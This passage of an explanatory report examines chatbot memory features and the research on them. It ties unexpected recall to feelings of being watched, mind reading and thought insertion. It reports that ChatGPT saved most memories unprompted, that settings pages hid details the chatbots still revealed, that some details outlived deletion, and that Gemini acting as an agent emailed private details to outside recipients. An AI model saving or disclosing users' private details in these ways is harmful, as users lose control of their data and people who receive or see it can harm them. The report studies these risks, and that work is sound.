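| Claude | On | Topics such as the user's work, projects, people and places | Tasks done by Cowork, Anthropic's agent |
| Copilot | On | Communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks | Activity on Bing, Edge and MSN |

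Default settings can differ for work accounts. Claude's memory is off for organisations until an owner turns it on. Microsoft says saving is on by default for people who use Copilot with a Microsoft 365 account. Even when memory is switched off, OpenAI makes separate, limited use of context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

The companies also differ in how they handle sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not save details about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. It never stores some information, including criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unprompted, but it now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Microsoft said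 in 2025 that Copilot did not remember "demographic or other sensitive data".

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested what the products kept. They opened free accounts for two invented people and worked 83 kinds of personal detail into ordinary requests, such as help with an email, without asking the chatbots to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but left the memories. ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83, Copilot 33, Gemini 28 and Claude 26. Despite Microsoft's earlier statement, Copilot's answers revealed names, family details and a domestic partnership.

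### Details the user never typed

An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks for a user, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email, if it has access to the user's accounts. Google's version for Gemini, Personal Intelligence, can combine email, photos, calendar entries and search history to give what Google calls "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a reply about a minivan that drew on road-trip photos, emails and a picture of the licence plate, so the owner did not have to type the plate number into the chat.

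MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) reported that the feature reached free users in the United States in March 2026 and that users have to choose which apps to connect. Once they have, it is on in every new chat unless they switch it off. Someone who agreed in March may well have forgotten by June. If the cellist had connected her mailbox, the chatbot could have learned about the cello from a receipt for new strings, and she could reread all her chats without finding the source.

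Details can also move between products. Claude's chat and its agent Cowork share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud, so something that comes up while the agent prepares a budget can appear in a later chat. Activity on Microsoft's search engine, browser and news site can shape Copilot's answers, and Microsoft says that a chat about holiday ideas can change what Bing and MSN show. The setting that gives Copilot this activity data was on by default in February 2026, according to BGR's *You Should Disable This Invasive New Microsoft Feature Right Now*. A Copilot user who talks about Portugal in a chat and then sees Portuguese hotels on a news page may therefore be right to think the two are connected.

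An AI agent may also pass personal details on to other people. Jarin and colleagues prompted Gemini to send emails to outside recipients from the accounts of their invented people. The emails disclosed 59 of the 83 kinds of detail at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage, even though these details did not appear in the sessions that produced the emails. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, so it shows that such leaks can happen but not how often they happen to ordinary users.

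### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on saved memories. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants donated their ChatGPT histories, which they had requested under the GDPR, the European Union data protection law that gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and most lived in Europe or the United States.

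The files recorded each time ChatGPT used its memory tool. The researchers matched each use to the user's previous message, so they had both the saved memory and the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced them contained 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven led to a memory.

The researchers searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each memory. Such phrases appeared in 84 messages, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% of memories without a detected command from the user.

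Searching for phrases gives only a rough count of requests to save a memory. The phrases that the paper lists are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It could also have counted a message about saving money as a request. Even if there were five times as many requests as the search found, ChatGPT would have created about 80% of the memories unprompted. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

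Dash and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o, to label what the memories contained. It found personal data in 28% of them, using the GDPR's definition, which includes harmless facts such as a name. A narrower legal category, which covers subjects such as health and religion, accounted for 7% of the memories, but 54% of participants had at least one of these, and 35% had a memory about their health. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. But they suggest that ChatGPT often saved the kind of information that OpenAI said it should not save unprompted.

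About half of the memories (52%) described something about the user's mind. Most of these concerned wishes, goals or preferences, and 14% mentioned emotions. One memory recorded that a user had "a fear of failure", particularly about major career decisions, and another that a user was lonely despite having friends and family. Such a note could easily seem to come from someone who had been studying the user, although the user had supplied the information.

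Most memories were fairly accurate. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's full history and judged that the user had stated 77% of them directly or in other words. It rated 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the "unsupported" memories were probably correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

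The researchers also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that predicts what ChatGPT might save and suggests less personal wording. For example, it could turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a small test of 36 messages, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed about as useful.

The study covers only saved memories, not what ChatGPT can draw directly from old conversations, so it probably understates how much personal detail ChatGPT can recall.

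### Where the surprises come from

If the 96% figure is representative, silent saving is the most common source of surprise. Users can't always find out what was saved by checking their settings. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's settings showed 33 of the 83 kinds of detail, but ChatGPT revealed 59 when the researchers asked about each one directly. Gemini and Copilot showed none in their settings but revealed 25 and 29 when asked. Claude was more consistent, with 21 both in its settings and when asked. Pasted text can also cause unintended saving. When the researchers pasted in emails and documents that happened to contain words such as "remember", Copilot kept 65% of the details, up from 40%.

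Temporary chats avoid some of this because they do not add to memory. But Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that the user has to choose one before saying anything private. They collected 179 incidents in which people had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten.

Wrong inferences are rarer but can be more puzzling. Suppose a man asks for gluten-free recipes because a guest is coming to dinner, and the chatbot saves that he has coeliac disease. Months later, it warns him about the bread in a restaurant. He never said he was ill, so he won't remember telling it that he was. Connected accounts create more opportunities for such mistakes, and when Google launched Personal Intelligence, it warned that users might encounter "over-personalization".

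A chatbot can also recall a detail accurately but bring it up where it does not belong. Harrison Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* recounts two complaints users made to *The Wall Street Journal*. A software engineer in Utah mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip, and said ChatGPT kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage for months afterwards. A British man living in the United States said it kept recommending British-style pubs he did not want to visit. These are users' own accounts and cannot show how common the problem is. A search that always returns the top few memories could produce this behaviour.

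On a shared account, the system may attribute one person's details to another. If a wife uses the family tablet to ask about renting a flat alone, the chatbot might later ask her husband about a move he never mentioned. Jarin and colleagues list shared accounts as a risk but did not test them.

Finally, deletion may not remove a detail completely. In ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so the cellist could delete her March conversation and still hear about the cello in June. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Turning off Copilot's memory does not delete the memories already saved. To remove a detail that Gemini found in a connected app, the user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the detail.

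Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked again. When they asked about the details one by one, ChatGPT still answered correctly 27% of the time and Copilot 24%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and never for Gemini. In a second set of accounts, which they had trained with pasted text, the figures were 28% for ChatGPT, 2% for Copilot, 5% for Claude and 8% for Gemini. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, especially about details such as relationship status, though the researchers chose unusual details to make guessing harder. The wait may also have been too short. OpenAI says that deletion takes time, and that when a user turns off references to past chats, it schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days, so ChatGPT could repeat a detail during that period even if the user has done everything the settings allow.

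## Why an unexpected recall can feel like being watched

A woman asks a chatbot to suggest a restaurant for lunch with her colleagues. It names three and adds, "Sit at the left end of the table, so that everyone is on the side of your good ear." She has kept her hearing loss secret at work. She mentioned it to the chatbot eight months ago, while asking about headphones, but has forgotten doing so.

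### Four explanations for one remark

She might think, "I must have told it." If the remark had come in the same session as her question about headphones, she could scroll up and see that she had. But the remark came in a new session, so she also has to believe that the chatbot can carry details between sessions.

She might think the chatbot guessed, since many people struggle to hear in restaurants and it could recommend a quiet corner to anyone. But a recall looks less like a guess the more specific it is, and a guess doesn't easily explain how the chatbot got the right ear.

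A user might remember reading that the chatbot has a memory feature. That explains how it could bring up an old detail, but not how it got one that, as far as she knows, she never shared.

Or she might think someone is watching her. That would explain both how the chatbot got the detail and why she can't remember sharing it, without her having to assume she forgot a conversation. Freeman's model suggests that a threatening explanation like this will come to mind sooner if she is already anxious.

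The chatbot recalls a personal detail because the user told it that detail and it stored what she said. If she rejects either fact, this explanation no longer makes sense to her.

### Forgetting what one has said

Psychologists call working out where a piece of information came from "source monitoring". Memories don't reliably include their source. Someone can be sure that a café has closed without knowing whether a friend told them or they read it on the door.

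The woman has a slightly different problem, because she has to work out where the chatbot got its information. This depends on remembering whom she has told, which psychologists call destination memory. She can think of only two people who know about her ear, her husband and her doctor.

People can easily forget telling a chatbot something. A user may have typed half a sentence about her ear eight months ago, when she was mainly thinking about headphones. She probably didn't ask the chatbot to remember it, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually saves memories unprompted.

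Some researchers think source-monitoring errors contribute to hallucinations, because a person might mistake their own inner speech for someone else's voice. But the woman could be puzzled by the chatbot just through ordinary forgetting, without making such an error.

When a user forgets telling a chatbot something, the forgetting matters most if she goes from "I don't remember telling it" to "I never told it". This step is tempting when the detail is a secret, because people expect to remember giving a secret away. If the detail were something ordinary, such as her shoe size, she would probably accept that she had mentioned it and forgotten.

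### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them. S means that someone is watching the woman through the chatbot, and R means that the chatbot makes the remark about her ear:

P(S | R) = P(R | S) P(S) / [P(R | S) P(S) + P(R | not S) P(not S)]

Before the remark, she thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is watching her. She also thinks that if someone were, there would be a 50% chance of the chatbot making a remark like this. Her estimate after the remark depends on how likely she thinks such a remark would be if nobody were watching.

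If she knows about the memory feature and accepts that she probably mentioned her ear, she might put this probability at 0.5 as well:

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

Her belief stays at 1%, because the remark is equally likely either way.

If she thinks that chatbots can't remember anything between sessions, the remark would have to be a very lucky guess, and she might put the probability at 0.005:

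0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

A single remark has raised her belief that she is being watched from 1% to about 50%. If she had started at 20%, it would have risen to about 96%. In both cases she reasoned correctly from a mistaken assumption about what the product can do.

### When she doubts the explanation

Her brother now tells her that the chatbot has a memory feature and that she must have mentioned her ear at some point. She isn't sure whether to believe him. Let t be the probability she gives to his explanation, assuming that nobody is watching her. The probability of the remark without surveillance is then:

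P(R | not S) = 0.5t + 0.005(1 − t)

| Trust in the explanation (t) | Belief in surveillance, starting from 1% | Belief in surveillance, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 70% |
| 0% | 50% | 96% |

If she wasn't suspicious to begin with, 10% trust is enough to keep her suspicion down to 8%. It reaches 50% only if she rules out the ordinary explanation altogether. If her suspicion started at 20%, the same 10% trust leaves it at 70%.

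Trust in the explanation can easily fall to 10% because both of its parts must be true. She might think there is a 50% chance that the feature exists and, if it does, a 20% chance that she told the chatbot about her ear, which makes a 10% chance of both.

If the chatbot recalled a second forgotten detail, the same arithmetic would take someone who started at 1% and has 10% trust from 8% to about 9%, because a memory feature that explains one recall also explains the next. Someone with no trust would go from 50% to about 99%.

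Her brother's reassurance may not help if she thinks a company spying on her would give the same explanation, because hearing it then gives her no evidence either way. If she thinks a guilty company would be especially keen to explain itself, the reassurance even counts, to her, as evidence of spying. Some doubt is also reasonable, because in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT revealed details that its settings page did not show. A user who checks the settings and finds nothing about her ear has therefore not ruled out the memory feature.

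Few people calculate like this. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people with psychosis may jump to conclusions because they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believe. In the example, with 10% trust, the remark is about nine times as likely if someone is watching as if nobody is. If the woman gives the remark double weight, represented roughly by squaring this ratio, her belief rises from 1% to 46%, when it should have risen to 8%.

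With full trust the ratio is 1, and squaring it still gives 1. This suggests that knowing about the chatbot's memory could protect even someone who jumps to conclusions, as long as they think of it before settling on another explanation.

### Creepy, worrying or persecutory

A belief that someone is watching, even a firm one, is persecutory only if the person also believes the watcher intends harm. Most people who dislike it when a chatbot unexpectedly recalls something about them don't come to believe that someone is watching.

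The woman might just find the remark creepy. She might feel uneasy for a moment without knowing exactly what is wrong, wonder how the chatbot got the information, and go back to choosing a restaurant.

She might worry about her privacy, for example that an insurer will learn about her hearing or that a colleague will see the remark on her screen. This is a reasonable concern, and she can do something about it by deleting the memory.

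She has a persecutory belief if she thinks her manager is reading her chats to force her out of her job. If she also thinks the seating advice was the manager's way of letting her know, she has an idea of reference.

A user who complains that "it's spying on me" could mean any of these. Researchers who counted such complaints in a survey would therefore learn little about paranoia unless they also asked users who they thought was spying and why.

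### What users say about being remembered

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. The participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly highly educated. A substantial group thought memory ended with the conversation. One said it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window", which was true of early chatbots. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training, and one participant wasn't sure a memory function existed. Even a participant involved in AI research had never used the feature.

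The 50% figure in the example comes from the belief that memory ends with the conversation. Zhang and colleagues did not test how participants who hold this belief would react to an unexpected recall, so it is only an inference that they would find one more suspicious.

Some interview participants also expressed distrust. One knew how to delete a memory but remained "skeptical" that the company would remove it from its database. Another compared having a chatbot infer personal information to "running naked". Others worried about scams, advertising calls and a chatbot working out their location. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such inferences could make people feel constantly monitored and lead them to censor themselves, but they did not measure these effects.

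Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. They saw its memory as more lasting, detailed and accurate than a person's, and as lacking emotion. This may partly explain why a recall is unsettling, since an acquaintance who remembered a passing remark from eight months ago in full detail might also seem to have been taking notes. However, these users were surprised by learning what ChatGPT had kept, and a detail that turns up in an unrelated conversation might feel different.

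An earlier study, *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023), found that a chatbot could seem more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what the user had said in a previous session, but that doing so could also raise privacy concerns. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), which reviews this work as background for a memory companion for older adults, identifies word-for-word repetition in particular as a cause of concern. The woman might therefore have found "a quieter table may suit you" easier to accept than a precise reference to her good ear.

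Users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends, partners or fictional characters, often complain that they are tactless. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users and asked eight of them in detail about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. A third had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it, but the problem came up anyway. This participant reported trouble with memory "every three or four days".

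Harrison Dupré recounts a similar complaint from the software engineer in Utah whose divorce ChatGPT kept bringing up. He said that the chatbot "wouldn't let go of it". He remembered telling it about the divorce, so he knew where the detail came from, and he was annoyed.

A person can also dislike the feature while understanding it well. Willison (2025) objected to it in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, six weeks after ChatGPT began referring to all past chats, and quoted OpenAI's explanation of the change. People often use "dossier" for secret files, but Willison was complaining about a product and didn't express a fear of persecution.

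The reactions in these accounts are mostly unease, annoyance and concern about data. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues quote anyone who thought particular people were using a chatbot to harm them. But the researchers were asking how to design better products and spoke to few people, so they could easily have missed a rare reaction, especially one that a participant might be reluctant to describe to a stranger.

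Some people have persecutory beliefs about AI. In a survey of 846 people, reported in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, 33 of the 241 at elevated risk of psychosis (13.7%) agreed that "AI is being used by others to harm me", compared with 17 of the 605 at low risk (2.8%). Some of those who agreed may have been thinking of an ordinary scam, such as a call from a faked voice.

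In the same survey, 61 people in the elevated-risk group (25.3%) agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions. So more of them saw AI as a source of information about hostile people than as a tool those people were using. The survey wasn't about memory, so it can't show whether an unexpected recall contributed to either belief.

### Who has linked recall with paranoia

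Several researchers have proposed explanations that come close to the woman's experience, though they mostly concern other technologies or other features of chatbots.

Bokhari and colleagues compare precise recommendations to monitoring, but they connect chatbots more with ideas of reference, because a fluent answer encourages people to see an intention behind it. Carlbring and Andersson also think that a chatbot's fluency makes its output seem intentional. Persistent memory could combine the sense of being monitored with the appearance of intention, since the remark about the woman's ear is both precise and addressed to her. This is an inference from their arguments.

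The closest evidence comes from research on social media. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* cites a systematic review suggesting that perceived surveillance and ambiguous online cues can increase suspiciousness and ideas of reference in vulnerable people. The review relied on case reports and observational studies, so it is weak evidence of causation. It also didn't examine chatbots that recall what a user has said.

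Psychiatrists who discuss chatbots have mostly worried about chatbots agreeing with users. But Psych News' *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* also says that persistent memory, together with mirroring and flattery, can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. That claim is about how memory might strengthen an idea the user already has, whereas the woman had no such idea until the chatbot mentioned her ear.

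*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, by Harrison Dupré, describes a hypothesis called the "amplification spiral", in which personalisation also plays a part. The psychiatrists who proposed it argue that chatbots can reinforce users' false beliefs when they copy users' way of speaking, tailor answers to their ideas and history, and avoid contradicting them. They say the hypothesis still needs testing. It mainly explains why a user would trust a chatbot too much, which is almost the opposite of the woman's problem.

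In *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues discuss how delusions develop jointly between a user and a chatbot. Their earlier preprint, *Delusions by design?*, proposes that chatbots may mirror, validate or amplify delusional content, partly because their designers aim for engagement and affirmation. Its abstract does not mention memory and leaves open whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable.

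According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the cases the group collected initially came from press reports. Such reports can suggest that recall mattered to someone, but they can't show whether the person would have felt watched without it. The idea that an unexpected recall can resemble surveillance is therefore plausible but untested.

Researchers could test part of this explanation with healthy volunteers by having a chatbot recall a minor detail each person had mentioned weeks earlier. They would tell only half the volunteers about the memory feature beforehand, then compare how suspicious the two groups became. If the Bayesian example is roughly right, the group that wasn't told should become more suspicious, particularly those who had forgotten mentioning the detail.

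### When people like being remembered

Many users enjoy being remembered. In interviews by Guo and colleagues, one person praised a chatbot companion for asking whether "the jasmine batch you made last time" had dried yet. Another said that when a companion remembered something on its own, "It feels like he is a real person." Some Chinese participants in interviews by Zhang and colleagues valued not having to repeat themselves, and one imagined that a chatbot with memory would be "like someone who knows you". For some, this sense of companionship outweighed their privacy concerns.

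Longer studies also find benefits. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, followed 24 people over ten sessions with a conversational system. People's sense that it remembered them was linked to telling it more about themselves, which in turn was linked to enjoying later sessions more. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* describes a similar result for CareCall, another conversational system, whose long-term memory supported familiarity and disclosure. CareCall's users still worried about privacy and about some topics, such as chronic illness.

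These findings are good evidence that recall doesn't usually frighten people, but weaker evidence about recalls that users can't explain. The person who made the jasmine batch presumably remembered discussing it and probably wanted the companion to remember it too, whereas the woman in the restaurant example didn't remember sharing the detail and had no wish for it to be remembered.

Pleasant recalls may also make a later unpleasant one more likely, because people who feel remembered tend to say more. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of 15 companion users, found that many shared more personal information as they came to feel closer to the chatbot. Several said that its friendly manner made them less cautious. Some removed conversations from its memory to control what it "knew" about them, but users can only delete disclosures they remember making.

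People can also change their minds about recall they once enjoyed. Harrison Dupré spoke to people who had been through delusional episodes involving chatbots. Many said ChatGPT's expanded memory had made them feel deeply seen, some for the first time in their lives. Some who have since recovered describe that intimacy as "manipulative".

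## Whether recall resembles mind reading or thought insertion

A user who feels deeply understood by a chatbot might say, "It knows what I'm thinking." Most people mean this figuratively. A frightened patient could mean mind reading, thought broadcasting or thought insertion, and a chatbot's recall resembles some of these much more than others.

Suppose a teacher is thinking of leaving his job and has told nobody at school. In April, he asks a chatbot where to go on holiday, and it suggests somewhere cheap "in case you do leave teaching".

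If he thinks the chatbot took this plan from his head, he believes in mind reading. If he thinks other people now have access to his thoughts, so that his pupils know about the plan as he stands at the board, he believes in thought broadcasting. In both cases, the thought that gets out is one he recognises as his own. For thought insertion, the words "leave teaching" would have to come up in his mind, and he would have to be sure that they were someone else's thought.

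According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the DSM-5 does not include mind reading among its themes of delusion, but a recent meta-analysis by Pappa and colleagues added it. A clinician who works through the manual's list might therefore not ask about mind reading, the belief that chatbot recall most resembles.

### What recall does and doesn't match

The teacher had typed something about leaving in February and has forgotten it. To conclude that the chatbot read his mind, he only has to mistake where it got the plan, which was from his typing and not from his thoughts.

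The match is closer still if he never typed the plan. He might have asked about pension rules one week and jobs for physics graduates the next, and the system might have inferred the plan from those questions. He could then reread every chat without finding it. If a colleague had made the same guess, he would probably just think her perceptive, because he knows how people guess things about each other, but he may have no idea how a chatbot does it.

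However, recall resembles mind reading only weakly, because it brings up what the teacher typed in February rather than what he is thinking now. One patient in the cohort studied by Burns and colleagues believed that Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time, which a stored note can do only by coincidence.

Thought broadcasting is a looser match because it involves an audience, and recall may involve only one chatbot that knows one plan. The University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients 'living in metaphor'* (2026) describes patients who felt that an audience could hear their thoughts at all times. For some, being mocked and shamed led first to a feeling of being watched and then to this one. The match is closer if the chatbot passes the detail on, as Gemini did when Jarin and colleagues got it to disclose private details in emails. If an agent mentioned the teacher's plan in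 an email to the head teacher, the head teacher really would learn what he was thinking. The Birmingham research also suggests that a humiliating detail would feel more exposing than a holiday preference, although it didn't test this with chatbots.

Bokhari and colleagues link chatbots to both thought broadcasting and ideas of reference because fluent replies seem intentional. This seems a better argument for ideas of reference than for broadcasting, since a reply that feels meant for the teacher gives him no sign that anyone else can hear his thoughts.

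Thought insertion is the worst match for chatbot recall. A patient with thought insertion has a thought in their own mind and attributes it to someone else, whereas the teacher reads a sentence on a screen that describes the plan as his.

### How researchers explain thought insertion

A chatbot might still contribute indirectly to thought insertion, but that depends on what causes the symptom, which researchers dispute. In *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, Langland-Hassan, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, reviews the main theories, including one he formerly defended.

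The most common theory is that patients lose the normal sense of producing their own thoughts. One version draws on research on movement. When someone lifts an arm, the brain uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares the prediction with the actual sensation. If the two don't match, the movement may feel like someone else's doing. Langland-Hassan applied this to inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads. If the comparison goes wrong, a person's own silent sentence could seem foreign. Patients might report the more sound-like sentences as voices and the fainter ones as inserted thoughts.

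If this theory is right, a chatbot that repeats the teacher's words should not cause thought insertion. He reads them on a screen, so his brain has no inner speech to misjudge. The chatbot could at most supply words that later run through his head and feel foreign, as a song or a newspaper could.

Other researchers, including Graham and Stephens, think patients disown thoughts they can't endorse, such as accusations or ideas that clash with everything else they believe. If so, it matters what the chatbot repeats. The teacher can easily accept that he is thinking of leaving. But if he typed "I hate those children" after a terrible day and the chatbot mentions it in June, he may be appalled. If the sentence then keeps coming back to him, he has a motive to disown it. Most people in his position would still say "I didn't mean it," which admits that the thought was theirs.

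Both theories have trouble explaining why a patient blames another person. Everyone has unbidden thoughts, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts that they can't control, yet they generally know that the thoughts are their own. Many theorists therefore propose that patients also have an impaired ability to reject implausible beliefs. Langland-Hassan thinks this creates a dilemma. If the impairment is general, patients should form delusions about every odd experience they have. If it affects only beliefs about who controls their thoughts, it explains what the delusion is about, and the odd experience is no longer needed to explain it.

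He now thinks most thought insertion is a form of persecutory delusion. On this view, no special feeling distinguishes inserted thoughts from other thoughts. The patient is prone to believe that others intend harm, and putting thoughts into someone's mind is an especially invasive form of harm.

Part of his evidence comes from two online forums for people with mental illness, where he searched for "thought insertion". The posts he quotes describe torment by spirits, governments, aliens and former acquaintances, though one person enjoyed their inserted thoughts and found them "comforting". People who go to a support forum are probably more distressed than average, so the posts may exaggerate how often the experience is threatening.

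Langland-Hassan also relies on studies that followed patients over time. Ellersgaard and colleagues assessed 411 patients at intervals over five years and found that the themes of their delusions were as likely to change as to stay the same. Patients often moved between themes such as mind reading or thought insertion and themes of persecution or reference.

The main evidence against Langland-Hassan is that the two symptoms don't usually appear together in patients' ratings. One study found a correlation of only 0.13 between paranoid delusions and a group of "bizarre" delusions that included thought insertion. He replies that the rating scales list the symptoms separately, so a clinician who hears about inserted thoughts may record those and overlook the paranoid delusions. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by re-rating recorded interviews with instructions to mark every symptom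 that applies.

If Langland-Hassan is right, a chatbot that repeats a user's words has no special power to cause thought insertion, but it could contribute indirectly. Its unexpected recall of a personal detail might help convince the teacher that the school is reading his chats. By September, his delusion might have changed into a belief that the school is putting thoughts into his head, even though the chatbot has done nothing new.

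### The best case for insertion

A more direct route would involve words that came from the chatbot. For example, a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot replies that she "keeps the peace at her own expense". The system saves this as a note about her. Over the next six weeks, the phrase turns up in answers about a work rota, a birthday party and a landlord who won't fix a tap. Then she lets a man go ahead of her in a queue, and the words "Keeping the peace at your own expense again" come into her head.

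She would never have put it that way herself. "That's not my thought," she tells a friend. "The chatbot put it there."

She is partly right, since the phrase did come from the chatbot, and she met it so often because of persistent memory. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which modelled how false beliefs grow in conversations between people and chatbots, gives some reason to expect such repetition. It found that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, ahead of its influence on the user or the user's influence on it. A saved phrase could extend this consistency into new sessions, although that is an inference from the finding.

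A wrong inference would seem even more foreign. The system might conclude from the quarrel that the woman is afraid of her sister, and say so several times. When her sister next rings, the woman might think, "I'm afraid of her," and notice that she doesn't feel afraid. Dash and colleagues' figures suggest that such poorly supported notes are uncommon but not negligible.

Some researchers have proposed that long conversations with chatbots could confuse people about where their thoughts come from. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that users may experience a chatbot's answers as elaborations of their own concerns, which could make it harder to tell what they produced from what came from outside. Hudon and Stip suggest something similar, drawing on mental automatism, the psychiatrist Gaëtan de Clérambault's term for mental activity that seems to go on by itself. They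 add that users may come to feel the chatbot is an extension of their own mind. Neither paper measured this confusion. Someone who feels that a chatbot is part of their mind might also be less inclined to call its words foreign.

### Why influence is different

People get most of their phrases from somebody else. A man with an advertising jingle stuck in his head knows that he didn't write it and may badly want it to stop, but he doesn't doubt that he is the one remembering it. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot's words running through her head would say, if asked, that she was thinking them and had picked them up from the chatbot.

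A patient with thought insertion answers differently. Langland-Hassan quotes one, from a 1970 report, who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into their mind and that there were no other thoughts there. This patient was describing whose thoughts they were, not where an idea came from.

Langland-Hassan also points out that calling a thought "inserted" implies that someone put it there on purpose, not just that someone caused it. But the woman's phrase reached her through automatic steps that nobody designed with her in mind. If she came to believe that the company had planted it to weaken her, her experience would be much closer to the clinical symptom.

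Definitions of thought insertion differ. Under the Scale for the Assessment of Positive Symptoms, a standard rating tool, patients have the symptom if they believe that thoughts other than their own have been put into their mind. The Present State Examination, an older interview, requires them to experience thoughts that are not their own intruding into their mind. A woman who was convinced that the company behind a chatbot had put its thoughts in her head, but whose thoughts felt ordinary, would meet only the first definition.

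Chatbot memory could more easily contribute to the belief that thoughts are being inserted than to the experience of having thoughts that feel foreign. The woman can open her settings and find the exact words that came to her in the queue. For most people this would explain where the phrase came from. Someone who already suspected the company could take it as proof that the company had put the phrase in her mind, but nothing on the settings page would make her own thinking feel foreign.

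### The few documented examples

The largest set of figures comes from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, the survey of young adults in the United States. Three of the survey's statements describe experiences close to mind reading or thought insertion.

| Statement | Agreed, elevated risk of psychosis (241 people) | Agreed, low risk (605 people) |
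|---|---|---|
| "AI tries to read or manipulate my thoughts" | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| "AI helps me understand that others are reading or manipulating my thoughts" | 23.7% | 8.4% |
| "AI tries to control my behavior" | 13.7% | 4.1% |

The wording combines reading thoughts with manipulating them, so the answers don't distinguish mind reading from anything like thought insertion. Some people may also have taken "manipulate" to mean ordinary persuasion. Someone who thinks chatbots flatter users to keep them talking could reasonably agree with the first statement.

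In *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, 12 of 29 court judgments from Quebec described a person who believed that AI directed their thoughts, behaviour or life events. The study didn't count thought insertion separately, so the same category would include someone who believed that an algorithm had arranged their divorce. Its definition of AI also included surveillance technology, so many of these beliefs may have had nothing to do with chatbots.

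Research on earlier technology contains a few closer matches. *I tweet, therefore I am*, a systematic review, found 13 papers on psychosis and the use of social media or the internet. One described a patient who believed their thoughts were being broadcast online. Three others described people who felt that an online presence controlled their movements, which resembles thought insertion but involves actions rather than thoughts. The review lists no case of thought insertion.

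Some patients in Burns and colleagues' cohort believed that text messages could transmit their thoughts. If they meant transmission to other people, this was a form of thought broadcasting. Chatbot memory is very unlikely to have contributed, because the belief was about text messages and the records end in May 2024, when OpenAI had only recently begun testing memory.

One of the forum posts that Langland-Hassan collected names AI as a source of inserted thoughts, alongside a chip, God, extraterrestrials and past lives. He retrieved it in February 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so the person who wrote it evidently didn't need a chatbot, with or without memory, to blame AI for their thoughts.

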